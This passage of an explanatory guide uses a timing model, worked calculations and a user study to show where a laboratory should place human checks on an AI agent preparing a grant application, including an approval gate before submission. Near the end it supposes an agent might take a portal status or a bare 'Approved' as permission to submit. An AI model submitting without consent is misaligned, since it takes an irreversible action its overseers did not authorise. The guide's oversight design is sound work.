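The sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *P*(no error) is the product of the success chances of those steps. *P*(first error at *m*) is the chance that every step before *m* succeeds and *m* fails. Diagnosis covers steps *i* + 1 to *m*, and the agent redoes steps *m* to *j*. *V* is the expected time from a given step onwards if the user chooses the best remaining checks, and is zero once the last check succeeds. After an error at *m*, the user knows the earlier steps are right and continues from *m* − 1.

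Because each value depends on later ones, the solver works backwards. The model always puts a check after the last step, so there is only one option just before that step. The solver calculates the expected time for that option, uses it to compare the options one step earlier, and continues back to the start. It records the best next check from each position, and the user follows these choices forwards from the start.

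Zhou and colleagues leave correction time out of the solver. The user has to correct every error no matter when they find it, so correction time doesn't affect which schedule is fastest.

### A two-step example

For example, a task might have two steps, each with an 80% chance of success. Confirming takes one unit of time, and so does diagnosing or redoing one step. After an error, the user keeps to the same schedule.

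Let *B* be the expected time once the user has verified the first step. The user confirms the second step, and with a 20% chance has to diagnose it, wait for the agent to redo it and check again:

*B* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *B*), so *B* = 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75

Let *E* be the expected time with a single check at the end. There is a 20% chance that the first step is wrong, which means one diagnosis, two steps to redo and another check of the whole task. There is a 16% chance that only the second is wrong, which means two diagnoses, one step to redo and then *B*:

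*E* = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), so *E* = 2.36 ÷ 0.8 = 2.95

Let *S* be the expected time with a check after each step. If the first step is right, *B* remains. Otherwise, the user diagnoses it, the agent redoes it and the user checks it again:

*S* = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + *S*), so *S* = 2.8 ÷ 0.8 = 3.5

With an 80% success rate, the single check is faster. With 50%, the same equations become:

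- *B* = 1 + 0.5 × (2 + *B*), so *B* = 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4
- *E* = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + *E*) + 0.25 × (3 + 4), so *E* = 4.25 ÷ 0.5 = 8.5
- *S* = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + *S*), so *S* = 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8.0

Checking after each step is now slightly faster. The two schedules break even at a success rate of about 62%. (The full model can switch to the better schedule after an error, which lowers the slower figure in each pair, to 3.39 and 8.25, but doesn't change which schedule wins.)

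Assuming equal times for each step is unrealistic for a grant application, since reading the call takes an hour and writing the application takes days. If redoing the second step takes ten units of time instead of one, the single check takes 7.45 units and checking after each step takes 5.75, even with an 80% success rate. An early check is therefore worth more when a lot of work depends on the step it covers, even if the agent is fairly reliable.

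Zhou and colleagues found similar patterns in simulations of a 16-step task. When the agent got at most 70% of steps right, the model placed a check after nearly every step, and at 99% it kept only the final check. When a few steps were much less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered around them.

### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedules with 48 people from a university community. The tasks, which took eight to 16 steps, were filling a shopping cart, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The agent was simulated, with fixed running times, and the researchers planted errors copied from real agents' failures.

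Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred them. Each check also took 38% less time, because people only had to consider the most recent steps.

| Where the error was | Change in total time with intermediate checks |
|---|---|
| Early in the task | About 29% less |
| In the middle | About 2% less |
| Late in the task | 4.5% more |

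The average saving depends on how many errors the agent makes. Both runs in each pair contained an error at the same point, but in a run without errors the extra checks only add time. The schedules are based on success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, from agents that are now more than a year old. A more reliable agent would need fewer checks.

The participants also compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so their results don't show that it is better than other sensible schedules with intermediate checks. The evidence for where the model places checks comes from simulations, in which its schedules were slightly faster than the best schedules with randomly placed checks.

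### The cost of a wrong submission

The model measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step that went wrong. That assumption is reasonable for a draft budget but wrong for a submitted application, because redoing a step can't undo a false certification.

After NIH receives an application without errors, the investigator and the signing official have two business days to view the assembled version. The official can reject it and submit a corrected one, but NIH warns that the viewing period does not extend the deadline and that the agency may not accept a late correction. If an application passes the automatic checks with a blank or duplicated attachment and nobody fixes it by the due date, reviewers score it as it is, according to *Don't Derail Your Application*, advice from NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID). If the deadline is 5 p.m. on Friday, a team that submits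 at 4:50 still gets the two days to view its application but has only ten minutes to correct it on time.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that errors can cost money or do irreversible harm. They suggest adding these consequences to the model and requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. A later model, in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), accounts for more factors: the delay to each task, the agent's own searches, the interruption, and the person's time to answer. This model would suit a research office where one representative handles several applications at once, but it omits the loss from a wrong submission.

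The laboratory can therefore use the timing model to place checks while the application is still a draft, but not to decide whether the representative must approve the submission. The model includes a final check by assumption, so it can't show that the check is worth making. It also places that check after the last step, so if the laboratory entered "submit" as the last step, the check would happen when the agency already had the application. The last step should be final assembly, followed by the approval gate.

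### Three checks for the laboratory

The laboratory doesn't have reliable success rates for each step, so a precise schedule would be guesswork. But the model suggests checking where a short review can prevent a lot of rework:

| Check | When | Who checks | What they compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Monday, before the agent starts drafting | The head of the laboratory and the research office | The agent's notes with this year's call, including the funding limit and who may apply |
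| Budget | Wednesday, before the agent writes the justification | The head of the laboratory for salaries and prices, the research office for the budget rules | Each figure with the letter, quote or rule it comes from |
| Final assembly | Thursday, when every form is complete | The head of the laboratory | The attachments, the shortened abstract and everyone's role with the versions the team agreed on |

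The eligibility check is short, and the whole application depends on it. If the laboratory can't apply, finding out early saves the rest of the week's work. The budget check comes before the justification because the two documents share the same figures, and correcting one is easier than correcting both. The final check covers mistakes the agent can introduce after the earlier checks, such as attaching the wrong file. The research office could add a check if its agent often gets a particular form wrong, but too many prompts might make people read each one less carefully.

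*FundingClaw* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a grant proposal's rationale, then its research plan, then the account of the applicant's earlier work. The system can pause between stages so that the researcher can read the text and ask for changes. Those stages cover the scientific text, so a team using FundingClaw would still need its own checks on eligibility and the budget. A laboratory that relies on the pauses should make sure they are on, because they are optional, even though the paper's ethics statement describes them as requiring the researcher's review.

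A check can also miss the error. In the eight-participant study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In the pizza-order study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also had people use an agent to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The timing model treats every step before a successful check as correct, but the representative should still review the budget on Friday even if two people approved it on Wednesday.

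The program can also save a fingerprint of each approved stage, so that the reviewer learns if the budget changes after Wednesday's check.

#### Approving a stage is not consent to send

Even if the head of the laboratory has approved all three stages, the agent still needs the representative's consent on Friday.

Grants.gov also separates finishing an application from submitting it. The "Complete and Notify AOR" button changes the workspace's status to "Ready for Submission" but "does not submit the application", according to the portal's help page, *Complete the Application and Notify AOR*. Harvard Medical School's *Tips for Using NIH’s Application Submission System & Interface for Submission Tracking* explains that the status "All Components Validated" in ASSIST, NIH's preparation system, means only that validation found no errors. An agent could easily mistake either status for permission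 to submit.

The laboratory should record what each approval covers, for example "Budget of $198,400 approved for drafting the justification". If it records only "Approved", the agent or a colleague may later take that as consent to submit.
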